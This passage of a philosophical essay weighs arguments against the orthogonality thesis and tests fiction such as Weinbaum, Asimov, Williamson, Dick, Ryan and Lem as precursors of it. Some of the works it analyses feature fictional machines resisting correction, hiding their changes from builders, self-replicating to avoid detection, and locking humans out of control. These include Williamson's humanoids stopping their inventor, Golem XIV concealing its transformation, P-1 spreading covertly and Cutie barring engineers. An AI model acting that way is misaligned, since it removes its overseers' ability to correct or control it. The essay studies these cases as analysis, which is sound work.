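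Another reader complained that nobody holds the view under attack, because the thesis is about which minds someone could design, and everyone agrees that competition makes some goals more likely than others. This is right about the weak form, which the author accepts anyway, but less clearly right about the strong form. Yudkowsky writes that it would contradict the thesis if a machine had special difficulty making sure it would go on pursuing its goal, while machines that were nice to all sapient life had no such difficulty. The drawbacks of staying devoted to paperclips, if they are real, would be a difficulty of this general kind. The claim about who wins a competition contradicts neither form, since a machine can be well designed and still lose.

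Some defenders may also rely on a stronger claim than the thesis itself. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses them of a "switcheroo", in which they argue that hostile AI is possible and then treat it as likely. Anyone who reasons this way needs an answer to the selection argument, because showing that a machine is possible doesn't show that it will last.

### Intelligence that evolved to serve values

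In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen also appeals to selection, but he focuses on what natural selection has already done to living things. In his account, intelligence developed in the service of values. An animal spits out a bitter berry before it can be poisoned, so its sense of taste protects it from being eliminated by natural selection. Eyesight likewise concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores everything else. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

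Heylighen goes further and argues that a mind with one overriding goal couldn't cope with the real world. He bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possibilities are relevant to a decision. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. A paperclip machine that tried to list every possible obstacle would have to include termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and would never finish. He thinks real minds avoid this because their many different values direct their attention to what matters.

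Chess is an awkward example for him, because programs whose only goal is to win play it far better than any human. They learn which moves look promising and ignore most of the others. This suggests that an intelligent machine needs a good sense of what is relevant, but that a single goal can be enough for it to develop one. The sand-counting machine, for example, would learn to pay attention to tides and ignore the price of wheat.

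Heylighen can fairly answer that a beach is much less predictable than a chessboard. He believes that language models cope with open-ended situations because they absorbed human values along with human knowledge, a claim that depends on evidence about those models. But even if human values are one way to acquire a sense of relevance, they may not be the only way.

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he does not expect machines to revolt like the resentful ones in fiction. Like Pinker, Zador and LeCun, he attributes the desire to dominate to natural selection. He adds that people select AI systems for being useful, so he expects them to be submissive and to flatter their users.

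### Intelligence and cooperation in people

If intelligence made minds kinder, more intelligent people might treat each other better. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), by the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, seems at first to show this. They tested participants' abstract reasoning and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Members of each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another for money.

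In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect, which earned them the following points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 | 12 |
| **You defect** | 50 | 25 |

Defecting always earns more in a single round. But in the main version, the same two people had a 75% chance of playing again after every round, so a player who defected might lose her partner's cooperation in later rounds.

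Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. The gap came from small but persistent differences in how players responded after a partner cooperated.

The more intelligent players may have cared more about their partners, but a purely selfish player also had good reason to cooperate. A pair could expect to play four rounds. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points by always cooperating. If you always defect, you get 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the others, for an expected total of 125.

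Other results fit this selfish explanation better. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, the higher-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the lower-scoring ones. Under the same assumption about your partner, cooperating would now earn 96 points and defecting 75, so you would gain much less by cooperating. Kinder players would have had just as much reason to be kind as before. The researchers also compared groups that differed in agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, and found that it affected cooperation only temporarily.

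The experiment is therefore better evidence that intelligence improves strategy than that it changes ends. Purely selfish players, such as Kant's intelligent devils, would also have done well in it. The players may still have cared about each other, and a game in which generosity costs money and can never be repaid would test that better. But all the players were human, so any link between intelligence and kindness might depend on feelings that a machine need not have.

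### Which stories the arguments would restore

Some of these arguments would make certain fictional machines more realistic if they were sound, though usually on a further condition.

| Argument | Story it would restore | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (Socrates, Kant and the comparison with mathematics) | The wise machine | Moral truths must move every mind that learns them, and must favour keeping people alive |
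| Questioning one's goals (Müller and Cannon) | A machine that outgrows its original purpose | The machine must have some standard other than its present goal |
| Learning one's goals (Petersen) | The wise machine | What it learns must include concern for other people's goals |
| Competition (Land and the 2026 essay) | A machine that grows beyond people and loses interest in them, like Samantha in *Her* | Wanting intelligence for its own sake must be an advantage |
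| Evolved values (Heylighen) | A loving or resentful machine | The machine must have evolved much as social animals did |
| Cooperation in repeated games | A machine that cooperates with people | Cooperation must continue to pay |

None of these arguments shows that a machine would become resentful just by becoming more intelligent. The argument from moral knowledge comes closest in one respect. If owning an intelligent robot is wrong, a robot that understood this and was moved by it would object to being owned, as Radius does in *R.U.R.* But such a robot would presumably also understand that exterminating humanity is worse.

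Evolution could produce real resentment more directly. Machines that had competed and cooperated for long enough might come to resent free-riders, as Bostrom's social alien might. Their history would then be the cause, and a less intelligent machine with the same history could be just as resentful.

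## Fiction before 2001 with intelligent minds and nonhuman goals

In July 1934, almost seventy years before Bostrom described his paperclip machine, the magazine *Wonder Stories* published a story about a creature that does nothing but make bricks. It has been crossing a Martian desert for half a million years and will continue for as long as it can find silicon to live on. Two decades later, Philip K. Dick wrote about automatic factories that keep producing goods after a war, whether or not the survivors want them. Based on these stories, one could reasonably claim that science fiction readers knew the idea behind the paperclip machine long before philosophers did.

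H. G. Wells described minds far greater than human ones that felt no sympathy for people. Jack Williamson wrote about robots that ruin human life without malice, by following a single instruction. John W. Campbell, an influential science fiction magazine editor, asked his writers for creatures that think as well as people do but not like people. If these examples express the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom only named an idea that storytellers had been using for a century.

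The precursor test can be applied to each work separately. To illustrate the thesis, a work must depict a highly intelligent mind whose final goal is foreign to human motives and stays the same as its intelligence grows. To state it, the author must also make the point about minds in general.

### Wells's Martians

In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians watch the Earth through telescopes, then cross space, defeat the British army and feed on human blood. Wells's narrator calls their intellects "vast and cool and unsympathetic" and says their minds are to ours as ours are to those of animals. The Martians are a clear counterexample to the assumption that great intelligence brings kindness.

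The Martians in Wells's *The War of the Worlds* have an ordinary motive for invading. Their planet is cooling, and they need a warmer one to survive. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Aliens* describes them as Darwinian competitors and notes that Wells deliberately put his readers in the position of people Britain had colonized. His narrator asks people not to judge the Martians too harshly, since European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians. The comparison works only if readers recognize the Martians' aims as their own, so Wells had good reason to give the Martians a humanlike goal.

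Wells's narrator also suspects that the Martians descend from beings rather like humans, whose brains and hands developed at the expense of the rest of their bodies. He says that a brain without a body would become "a mere selfish intelligence", with none of the emotions on which human feeling rests. This separates intelligence from kindness, but it assumes that a mind without emotions will look after itself, so it doesn't leave the goal open. That is close to one of the views Yudkowsky calls inevitabilist, that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival. Bostrom's sand-counting machine has no human emotions either, but it would let someone dismantle it if that led to more counting.

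The aliens in J. H. Rosny aîné's *Les Xipéhuz* (1887), which the encyclopedia also discusses, have much stranger bodies. They are geometrically shaped mineral beings who fight prehistoric humans. But unfamiliar motives are harder to invent than unfamiliar bodies, and the man who studies the aliens in order to defeat them recognizes much of their behaviour and admires some of it.

### The aliens in "A Martian Odyssey"

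The brick-maker comes from Stanley Weinbaum's *A Martian Odyssey* (1934). Jarvis, a chemist on the first expedition to Mars, crashes his small rocket 800 miles from his ship and starts walking back. He rescues a birdlike Martian, whom he calls Tweel, and they travel together past several kinds of creature. Frederik Pohl, a science fiction writer and editor, wrote in 1959 that earlier aliens had always been men in another shape, and that Weinbaum's differed in their "drives, goals and thought processes". If Pohl was right about goals, this story should do well on the test.

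Tweel is clearly intelligent. When Jarvis draws the inner solar system in the sand, Tweel adds the moons of Mars and puts the Earth's moon in the right place. He learns only six or seven words of English but explains complicated ideas with them. He says "No one-one-two," referring to their earlier arithmetic lesson, to tell Jarvis that the brick-maker isn't a reasoning creature.

Jarvis never learns a word of Tweel's language, in which nothing seems to have the same name twice. After Jarvis points to himself and then to the Earth in the sky, Tweel leaps 75 feet into the air and lands on his beak in the middle of the drawing. Jarvis has no idea why. He concludes that their minds are "alien to each other".

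Tweel's goals are much easier to understand than his thoughts. When hostile creatures corner him and Jarvis, Tweel could easily jump to safety, but he refuses to leave Jarvis, who once saved his life. Jarvis says few men would do as much. Such loyalty is a human motive, so Tweel doesn't meet the second condition.

The brick-maker fails for a different reason. Its behaviour looks like the paperclip machine's, but it has no mind, so it can't show which goals an intelligent mind might have. It eats silicon and produces solid silica as waste, in the form of a brick every ten minutes. It stacks the bricks around itself until they cover it, then breaks out and starts again a little further on. Jarvis calls it "brainless" and "just a mechanism", and compares its bricks to the carbon dioxide people breathe out.

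The best candidates in the story are the barrel-shaped creatures who live in a city of mud. They have four legs, four arms and a ring of eyes. They run back and forth with carts of stones, sand and bits of plants, which they tip under an enormous wheel that grinds each load to powder. Now and then one of them pushes its cart aside and calmly lies down under the wheel, and another takes over the cart. Elsewhere in the tunnels, machines turn but don't appear to do anything. Jarvis can see "no rhyme nor reason" in any of it.

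These creatures may not be highly intelligent. They have electric light, machines and copper darts, and a phrase that Jarvis speaks to one of them soon spreads to the rest. But when Tweel sets fire to a cartload of plants, the creature pushing the cart keeps walking at the same pace. Tweel says of them, "One-one-two—yes! Two-two-four—no!" Jarvis takes this to mean that their intelligence follows a different logic from ours, but he admits that Tweel may have meant they can manage only simple ideas.

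It is also unclear whether their goal is foreign to human motives, because Jarvis never finds out what it is. The powder sifts away somewhere, perhaps to feed the colony. The workers who lie down under the wheel might be old or sick. An ants' nest could look just as senseless to someone who knew nothing about ants. Jarvis can explain only their attack on him. As he admits to his crewmates at the end, he had taken a glowing crystal that heals damaged flesh, and creatures with almost any goal would have reason to defend something so useful.

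The barrel creatures are strange because nobody can tell what they want. The paperclip machine's goal is known exactly, but people are surprised that such an intelligent mind could have it.

Some writers in the 1940s took this further, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. In Robert Heinlein's "Goldfish Bowl" (1942), an unseen intelligence locks two men in a featureless room, and they wonder whether it has any interest in them. In Fredric Brown's "The Waveries" (1945), beings made of electromagnetic energy arrive on Earth, and people decide they will never know whether the visitors can think. These stories suggest that humans might fail to understand another mind. That could be true even if the orthogonality thesis were false, since all intelligent minds might share a goal that humans didn't recognize.

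Weinbaum came closer to the thesis in a less famous story, "The Lotus Eaters" (1935), in which two explorers on Venus meet an extremely intelligent plant. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Weinbaum, Stanley G* calls the story an interesting attempt to imagine how such a plant would see the world. The plant fully understands that less intelligent animals are eating its species to extinction, but it has no will to prevent this.

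Here Weinbaum separates intelligence from desire more sharply than he does with Tweel or the barrel creatures. In Hume's terms, the plant has reason but no passion for it to serve. It doesn't even care about itself, so Weinbaum also avoids the assumption behind Wells's "selfish intelligence". Instrumental convergence doesn't apply to the plant either, since a mind that wants nothing has no use for staying alive. But because the plant has no goal at all, it can't show that an intelligent mind might have a strange one.

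### What Campbell asked for

Campbell's request comes closest to a general statement in this tradition. The usual source is Isaac Asimov's "The Second Nova", his introduction to a 1974 collection of Weinbaum's stories. Asimov recalls Campbell asking for a creature that thinks at least as well as a human but "not like a man", and suggests that Tweel was the first such creature. Weinbaum can't have been answering the request, because he died in 1935, about two years before Campbell became editor of *Astounding*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Campbell, John W, Jr* lists Asimov among the new writers Campbell had discovered by 1939, so Asimov had plenty of opportunity to hear the request from him.

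Taken literally, the request is about thinking, so a writer could meet it without inventing an unusual goal. Tweel, for example, reasons strangely but is loyal in a familiar way. The paperclip machine might even fail to meet the request, because it may plan better than a ruthless human manager but in much the same way.

"Not like a man" can also cover what a creature cares about, and Pohl's praise of Weinbaum suggests that some writers understood it that way. Even then, Campbell was asking for a kind of character, which an editor can do without believing that such a creature could exist. He doesn't seem to have been claiming that intelligence could go with almost any goal.

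Campbell also asked writers for characters with human reactions. Strange Horizons quotes Lester del Rey, who wrote "Helen O'Loy", recalling the gist of the requirements Campbell published in a 1938 yearbook for writers: even if a character is a robot, "human readers need human reactions from him." This request doesn't strictly conflict with his other one, because a robot could reason strangely and still react in ways that people understand. But a writer who followed both would probably produce another Tweel. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Campbell also preferred stories in which humans outdo their alien rivals, and this influenced how writers portrayed aliens for at least a decade.

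### A robot with false beliefs

Machines are a better place to look for strange goals, because an engineer can give a machine a task that evolution would never have produced. Asimov's "Reason", which Campbell published in *Astounding* in April 1941, takes place on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble a robot called QT-1, or Cutie, to run it. Cutie refuses to believe that such weak creatures could have made him. He decides that his creator is the station's energy converter, which he calls the Master, and that the Earth and the stars don't exist.

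Cutie arrives at these beliefs by argument. UNC Charlotte's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, which collects passages from the story for philosophy students, quotes him as saying, "I accept nothing on authority." When the engineers build another robot in front of him, he replies that they only assembled parts the Master made. He then bars them from the control room just as an electron storm threatens to knock the energy beam off target, which would burn part of the Earth. After the storm, they find that Cutie has held the beam perfectly steady. He believes he was keeping the dials level because the Master wished it. Powell decides the robot's beliefs don't matter and leaves him in charge.

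Cutie rejects almost everything the engineers tell him about the world and still does the job they built him for, so the story illustrates well how beliefs can change while behaviour stays the same. It illustrates the orthogonality thesis only partly, because Cutie's intelligence doesn't change and the story doesn't show what would happen to his goal if he became cleverer. His new religion also requires the same things as his job. If he had concluded that the Master wanted the beam switched off, readers would have learned whether his reasoning or his built-in task controlled what he did.

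His motives are also more human than they first appear. He keeps the dials level to serve his creator, and many people have devoted their lives to serving a creator. Cutie is also fond of the engineers. The UNC Charlotte page attributes this to Asimov's Laws of Robotics, but as *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 22* points out, Asimov published "Reason" before he had explicitly stated the Laws. The magazine's readers in 1941 would simply have seen a robot who felt affection for two people he considered inferior.

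Powell makes one general observation, that cold logic can prove anything if you choose the right postulates. Hume said something similar about goals, which he thought reason serves but can't supply. But Powell is talking about beliefs, and evidence can correct a belief in a way it can't correct a final goal. A trip to Earth might have convinced Cutie that the planet existed.

### Robots that protect people

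Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) comes closer to meeting the test. Underhill, who sells household robots, discovers a rival company in town. Its black humanoids all share one central computer on a distant planet and follow the single directive "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They offer their services free and do everything much better than the machines he sells.

The humanoids soon forbid people to drive, use sharp tools or do anything else that might injure them. Anyone who remains unhappy gets drugs or a brain operation. The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the central computer, but they stop him and operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented them. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

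William Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, says that Williamson was looking at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle, not going back to the old theme of monstrous, hostile robots. The humanoids take control because people left to themselves get hurt. They don't hate anyone or want power for its own sake. Asimov's Machines, in "The Evitable Conflict" three years later, guide humanity on much the same principle.

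The humanoids also protect their directive from change. If they let Sledge alter it, people would be less safe, so a machine that cared only about safety would stop him. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill uses the same reasoning, but Williamson's story came almost sixty years before Yudkowsky wrote about AI motives in 2006. Williamson gives a simpler explanation, however. Because Sledge's earlier inventions had led to a terrible war, he built the computer so that nobody could interfere with it.

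The humanoids are highly intelligent, and their goal stays fixed as they spread to new planets and learn how to treat human unhappiness. It is harder to decide whether that goal is foreign to human motives. Most parents value their children's safety for its own sake, and some go much too far to protect it, but no person wants *only* to keep others safe, whatever this does to their freedom or happiness. The humanoids have this familiar motive without the others that would normally keep it in check. On a strict reading of the test, their goal isn't foreign enough, but a reader who considers it inhuman to want only one human thing could fairly count the story as an illustration of the thesis.

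### Factories that keep producing

The machines in Dick's "Autofac" (1955) have a goal more like making paperclips. After a devastating war, a network of underground factories supplies the survivors with food and other goods. The survivors want to take over production, partly because the factories are using up the remaining raw materials, but they can't get the factories to stop.

Arguing with the factories achieves nothing, so the survivors try tricks. They return a delivery of milk with a complaint that it is "pizzled", a word they have made up, and the network sends a machine to ask what is wrong with the milk. Later they start a war between factories from different regions by piling up scarce tungsten where the factories will compete for it. The war leaves their local factory in ruins, but at the bottom they find machinery still running and firing metal seeds into the sky. Each seed contains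 the equipment to build a miniature factory, and some may be on their way to other planets.

Bostrom's paperclip machine also fills the Earth and then space with factories. The factories in Dick's "Autofac" have no human feelings about what they make, and no person wants endless deliveries of consumer goods for their own sake. Of all these works, Dick's story has the clearest example of an active machine with a goal that is easy to understand but foreign to human motives.

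The factories in Dick's story lack great intelligence. They can hold a conversation and fight a war, but a nonsense word confuses them and a heap of metal lures them into destroying one another. A reader could blame the whole disaster on the factories being too stupid to realize that nobody needs more goods, and the precursor test excludes such stories. To pass, the story would need machines that understood exactly what the survivors wanted and carried on anyway.

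### A program that wants to survive

In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that breaks into other computers and copies itself onto them. It learns from its failed attempts. He gives it something like hunger, so that it seeks more storage, and something like fear, so that it avoids detection. He believes he has shut the program down, but it keeps spreading. In time it becomes conscious, and three years later it contacts him.

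P-1, the program in Ryan's novel, wants to survive and to have more resources. Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument predicts that machines with many different goals would want both, but only as means to those goals. P-1 needs no further goal, because its programmer built these drives in from the start. The novel therefore illustrates another part of the thesis, that what a machine wants depends on what someone put into it. However, the desire to survive is also a human motive.

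P-1's relationship with Gregory is more human still. A program that cared only about storage and secrecy might still contact its programmer for practical reasons, since it depends on hardware that people can switch off and could use someone's help. Ryan gives P-1 reasons of this kind, but he also writes the relationship as one between a precocious child and a parent, as his title suggests. Nothing in Gregory's original instructions would lead a program to care about its programmer. To the extent that P-1 does care about him, its motives have become more human as it has grown, which is the opposite of what the third condition requires.

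### The works compared

| Work | Highly intelligent? | Goal foreign to human motives? | Goal unchanged as intelligence grows? | Claim about minds in general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The War of the Worlds* (1898) | Yes | No, survival | Not shown | Only that a mind without emotions would be selfish |
| "A Martian Odyssey" (1934): Tweel | Yes | No, loyalty | Not shown | No |
| "A Martian Odyssey": barrel creatures | Unclear | Unknown | Not shown | No |
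| "A Martian Odyssey": brick-maker | No | It has no mind to hold a goal | Not applicable | No |
| "The Lotus Eaters" (1935) | Yes | It has no goal | Not applicable | No |
| "Reason" (1941) | Yes | Partly | Not shown; it survives a change of beliefs | Only about beliefs |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| "Autofac" (1955) | Doubtful | Yes | Not shown | No |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Yes | No, survival and resources | Doubtful | No |

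None of these works meets the first three conditions without qualification, so none clearly illustrates the thesis, and none states it. "With Folded Hands" and "Autofac" come closest. A machine with the humanoids' intelligence and the factories' goal would be very much like Bostrom's paperclip machine, and both stories were in print by 1955. The claim that storytellers reached the thesis first is therefore wrong about these works, but not by much, since they contain most of the features of such a machine, though not in a single machine.

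### One strange mind and the general claim

It is less surprising that none of these authors met the fourth condition. A story can easily contain one intelligent mind with a strange goal, and if the mind is a coherent possibility, it casts doubt on the idea that all intelligent minds want what humans want. The orthogonality thesis claims much more than that, and one example can't show it.

A storyteller would need at least four characters to show even a small part of the orthogonality thesis: a dull machine and a brilliant one that both want to count sand, and a dull machine and a brilliant one that both want to help people. Readers could then see that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Such a story could be written, but it would cover only two goals out of an enormous number.

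The creatures in Weinbaum's story differ in both intelligence and behavior, so their variety doesn't help show that the two are independent. The cleverest, Tweel, is also the most loyal, and the brick-maker has no mind at all. A reader could just as easily conclude that minds become more like ours as they become more intelligent.

If a character stated the general claim, readers would still have to decide whether the author agreed. When Jarvis suggests that Tweel's view of the world may be as true as a human one, his captain answers that Tweel is "just daffy". Weinbaum clearly sympathizes with Jarvis, but he need not agree with everything Jarvis says.

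An essayist can surround a story with a general argument. Bostrom's 2003 passage about paperclips is a very short story, and it works as a statement of the thesis because of the argument around it. Most of the writers in the table had little reason to add such an argument to a story. Stanisław Lem could make one in the long philosophical essays he also wrote about technology.

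## Stanisław Lem's machine and alien minds

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist who also wrote philosophy about technology. His best claim to have anticipated the orthogonality thesis is *Golem XIV*, about a military supercomputer that loses interest in war and lectures on philosophy instead. He published the first part in 1973 and the whole book in 1981. It appears in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*. Golem is far more intelligent than any human, has almost no human motives, and explains at length why people were wrong to expect any. No machine or alien in Wells, Weinbaum, Williamson or Dick combines such intelligence with a general argument about minds.

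### A strategist that becomes a philosopher

*Golem XIV* is written as a scholarly edition published in 2047. In the foreword, an MIT scientist named Creve explains how the American government spent $276 billion on computers that were supposed to plan wars better than generals. Engineers stopped designing each model themselves and instead bred successive generations of programs inside a national computer network, then educated the results much as people bring up children.

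The builders wanted the machines to have certain fixed values, such as the national interest and obedience to the President. They built these values into the machines' structure instead of teaching them as a code of ethics, just as evolution built sexual desire into people, who can't will it away. A professor named Patch warned that a computer might still cross an "axiological threshold" and question every value its makers had given it. The White House dismissed his warning, and at first he seemed to be wrong. Engineers built one machine to have perfect morals, and it resisted every attempt to subvert it. Golem VI successfully commanded the Western alliance's war games.

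The more powerful models stop cooperating. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence. Golem XIV tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in American supremacy, and doesn't change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. Honest Annie, an even more powerful machine of a new design, stops answering anyone after nine months of education. An Army computer called Supermaster declares that geopolitics is nothing compared with ontology, the study of what exists.

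Golem's refusal of its military role is a kind of machine rebellion, but without resentment. Golem says it refused "because of the futility of the strategy", not because it hated evil, and that its polite manner hides neither scorn nor vindictiveness. Creve writes that "practically all motives of human thought and action are alien to it." Golem can imitate any personality, and it uses emotional language because people understand it better that way, but it has no feelings behind the words.

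### Intelligence without a person

In a short note on *Golem XIV*, Lem says that while writing one of Golem's lectures, he concluded that a brain can be separated from a human personality. He therefore had Golem say that simulating a particular character would constrain its mind. Lem adds that Golem's views are generally his own in an exaggerated form, but says he never held two of them: that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant, and that people should abandon their humanity to become more intelligent. He asks readers to take Golem's departure from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

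Golem argues that intelligence can be separated from character and self-preservation because of the order in which they evolved. Animals had individual characters and an instinct for self-preservation long before any of them had much intelligence, which came later to help them survive. Golem infers that a mind with a different origin can have intelligence that doesn't serve that purpose. It mocks the engineers who thought they had to copy human consciousness to make a machine think, comparing them to people who believe electricity requires storm clouds.

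This is a good argument against stories like Heinlein's about the lonely computer, and it is close to what Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019 about AI and the survival instinct. But it shows only that intelligence can exist without human motives. It doesn't settle whether such a mind could have almost any other goal or only a few.

Golem itself seems to think the range is narrow. It claims that "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it." It sees a strong individual character as a collection of defects that tie a mind to a few subjects and use up much of its power. This is a rule about how motives change as intelligence increases, and under the orthogonality thesis no such rule exists. If Golem were right, a brilliant machine with a strong personality might be possible, but it would be at a disadvantage. The weak form of the thesis could then be true even if the strong form were false.

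The paperclip machine would also be defective by Golem's standard, because it is wholly tied to one subject. But as Yudkowsky argues, it would still do science, and Golem gives no reason why its science would be worse than that of a machine with no attachments.

Golem's account of love has a similar problem. Golem says it neither has love nor wants it, because it knows that love is one of the ways evolution controls animals. But people who learn where parental love came from don't usually stop loving their children, so this knowledge probably isn't why Golem lacks love. A simpler explanation is that Golem never had the feeling, since Creve mentions that it has no equivalent of the brain centres that produce human emotions. This explanation fits the orthogonality thesis much better and is compatible with Lem's own note.

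### Whether Golem's goal survives its growth

Golem meets the first condition of the precursor test, high intelligence, but does not clearly meet the third, a goal that survives the growth of intelligence. In Lem's story, the more intelligent computers abandon the values their builders gave them, while the less intelligent ones keep them. If these computers were plotted on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals, the corner for a supremely intelligent machine devoted to American power would be empty.

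One possible defence of the thesis is Häggström's argument that a machine that gave up paperclips could never have had them as its final goal. Perhaps the Pentagon's engineers only thought they had installed the national interest as Golem's goal, and Golem really wanted something else. The thesis allows for this, because it doesn't say that anyone can install a goal at will.

But Lem's characters describe more than a failed installation. A witness at the official inquiry says that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave," and the court accepts that the machines' behaviour was the inevitable result of their development. Machines from different manufacturers turn away from war in the same few years. Armstrong calls this convergence and considers it very unlikely. The witness could be wrong, since all the machines came out of one military programme and something in their breeding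 or education might have caused the change. Nobody in the book tests that possibility, and the joke on the Pentagon works better if the result was inevitable.

A second defence relies on curiosity. Creve says that curiosity is the only trait Golem shares with people, and that nothing can restrain or destroy it. If Golem was curious from the start, its real goal may have been to understand the world. Greater intelligence would then have left this goal unchanged, and the builders would have tried and failed to add the national interest as a goal.

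That would satisfy the third condition but not the second, which requires a goal foreign to human motives, because many people also want to understand the world for its own sake. Creve calls Golem's curiosity cooler and more intense than a human's, but that is a difference of degree, and Golem itself says that it and humanity are almost perfectly alike in their "hunger for infinity". If Golem's curiosity only appeared later, it would be an unusual final goal that came with intelligence, and the third condition would fail again.

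Creve may also have misjudged Golem. He is a fictional admirer who admits he doesn't understand it, and his colleague Popp disagrees with him about whether it is interested in people. Lem's note about the book doesn't mention curiosity, so the remark isn't reliable evidence of what Lem believed about intelligent machines.

On a more ambitious reading, Golem has no given goal because its reason has freed itself from every purpose that others built into it. Golem describes itself as a free element that chooses its own tasks and obeys only the laws of nature. It says that an intelligence worthy of the name can question its own basis and must go beyond itself. Müller and Cannon have this kind of general intelligence in mind.

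It is hard to explain how such a machine would choose. Golem says that a choice comes from either individuality or calculation, and calls itself "not a person but a calculation". But a calculation can't rank two tasks without some standard. The planner with three plans couldn't choose between making 900 paperclips and helping 80 people until someone specified which of the two counted. If Golem ranks tasks by how much they would teach it, it has exchanged its old goal for the goal of understanding. If it has no standard, Lem hasn't explained why it studies the nature of intelligence instead of counting sand. The instructions for Golem's visitors leave the question open, describing its intentions as "largely unknown to us".

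Golem's remark about futility suggests another explanation for its refusal. Golem argues that neutralizing every nuclear weapon wouldn't bring peace, because people would go back to older weapons or invent new ones, such as artificial particles that secretly damage an enemy's descendants. A machine that still wanted to protect America could reach the same conclusion and refuse to plan nuclear attacks for that reason. But this wouldn't explain why Golem told the experts that America's position in the world didn't interest it.

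### Why Golem doesn't fight back

Creve reassures his readers that humanity is in no danger of a takeover, because Golem has no interest in power. Golem similarly says that people could smash a machine like itself, and "it will not counterattack; it will not even defend itself."

Instrumental convergence gives a reason to doubt this. A machine that wanted to understand the universe couldn't do so if it were destroyed, and more hardware would presumably help. In a mock encyclopedia in the same volume, Lem imagines languages so advanced that all the matter in the cosmos might not be enough to build a mind that could use them. A curious machine that took this seriously would have a motive to collect matter, as the paperclip machine does.

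Some of Golem's actions fit this prediction better than its words do. It hid its transformation from its builders until they could no longer control it, and it later compared itself to Daedalus, who didn't tell King Minos what feathers and wax could do. Before rebuilding its own mind, which might have destroyed it, Golem set up a program to revive itself. So it takes some care to survive when that serves its plans. Lem could explain its passivity by supposing that it cares more about leaving people alone than about surviving, but that would be a fairly humane goal, and nobody in the book explains why Golem would have it.

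Honest Annie's indifference is easier to explain. According to Golem, she can produce nuclear energy by thinking and no longer needs an electricity supply. She could also interfere in world affairs from a distance. Since people can't easily switch her off and she needs little from them, she has less reason than most machines to seek power over them. Her indifference could be consistent with many goals.

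### The ocean and the swarm

Lem's aliens are stranger than his computer. In *Solaris* (1961), an ocean covers most of a planet and seems to be a single living thing. Scientists have studied it for generations and filled libraries with theories. It builds enormous structures and lets them collapse. When the psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station, the ocean produces a living copy of his dead wife, apparently from his memories. He never learns whether she is a gift, an experiment or something the ocean made without any awareness of him.

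In *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, Barnouw (1979) cites *Solaris* among Lem's novels about intelligence that is radically alien to people. She quotes his warning that people might one day discover a form of reason so different from their own that they won't want to call it reason. Lem complained that other science fiction writers filled the galaxy with civilizations much like those on Earth.

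Like Weinbaum's barrel creatures, the ocean is a poor illustration of the orthogonality thesis, because nobody can tell what it wants. The best clue is that it somehow keeps the planet Solaris in a steady orbit around two suns whose combined pull should make the orbit unstable. Under Armstrong's informal rule for recognizing goals, a stable orbit would probably count as one of the ocean's goals. But almost anything living on such a planet would need a stable orbit, whatever else it wanted, so the one goal readers can identify is most likely instrumental.

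One of Kelvin's colleagues complains that people who travel into space are looking for mirrors, not other worlds. *Stanisław Lem’s vision of the future human* describes Lem's aliens as mirrors too, calling them an "anthropological mirror" in which people can observe humanity. If that is their main purpose, the ocean's silence shows how people behave when they can't understand something. Lem may still have believed that such a mind was possible, but the novel wouldn't need to be right about alien minds to succeed, any more than *R.U.R.* needs to be right about robots.

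The opponent in *The Invincible* (1964) is much easier to explain. A spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to an earlier expedition. One of its scientists works out that machines left behind by an alien civilization have been evolving there for millions of years. Tiny metal particles won out over the large, clever machines. The particles need little energy and can do almost nothing alone, but they gather into clouds when something threatens them. These clouds produce magnetic fields strong enough to erase the memories of people and computers. The clouds defeat the ship's most powerful machine, and the crew has to leave.

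The swarm fails the first condition of the precursor test, because it wins without much intelligence. It doesn't hate the crew, and Rohan, the officer who sees the most of it, comes to think that people shouldn't destroy it. Lem's novel is better evidence about a different argument, that competition between machines favours those that value intelligence for its own sake. On the novel's planet, competition favoured simple machines over intelligent ones. A story can't show how often that would happen, but this one is a coherent example of selection leading away from intelligence, a possibility that a commenter illustrated with ants.

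### Machines that keep what people gave them

Lem's "Ananke" (1971) seems to contradict the idea that a machine's mind can be separated from a human personality. A huge new spaceship crashes while landing on Mars, and a pilot named Pirx helps investigate. He discovers that its computer requested more and more unnecessary measurements during the landing, became overloaded, mistook the situation for an emergency and tried to take off again. Cornelius, who trained the computer, had once been Pirx's commander and compulsively rechecked everything. He had set the computer such exhaustive exercises that it acquired his habit.

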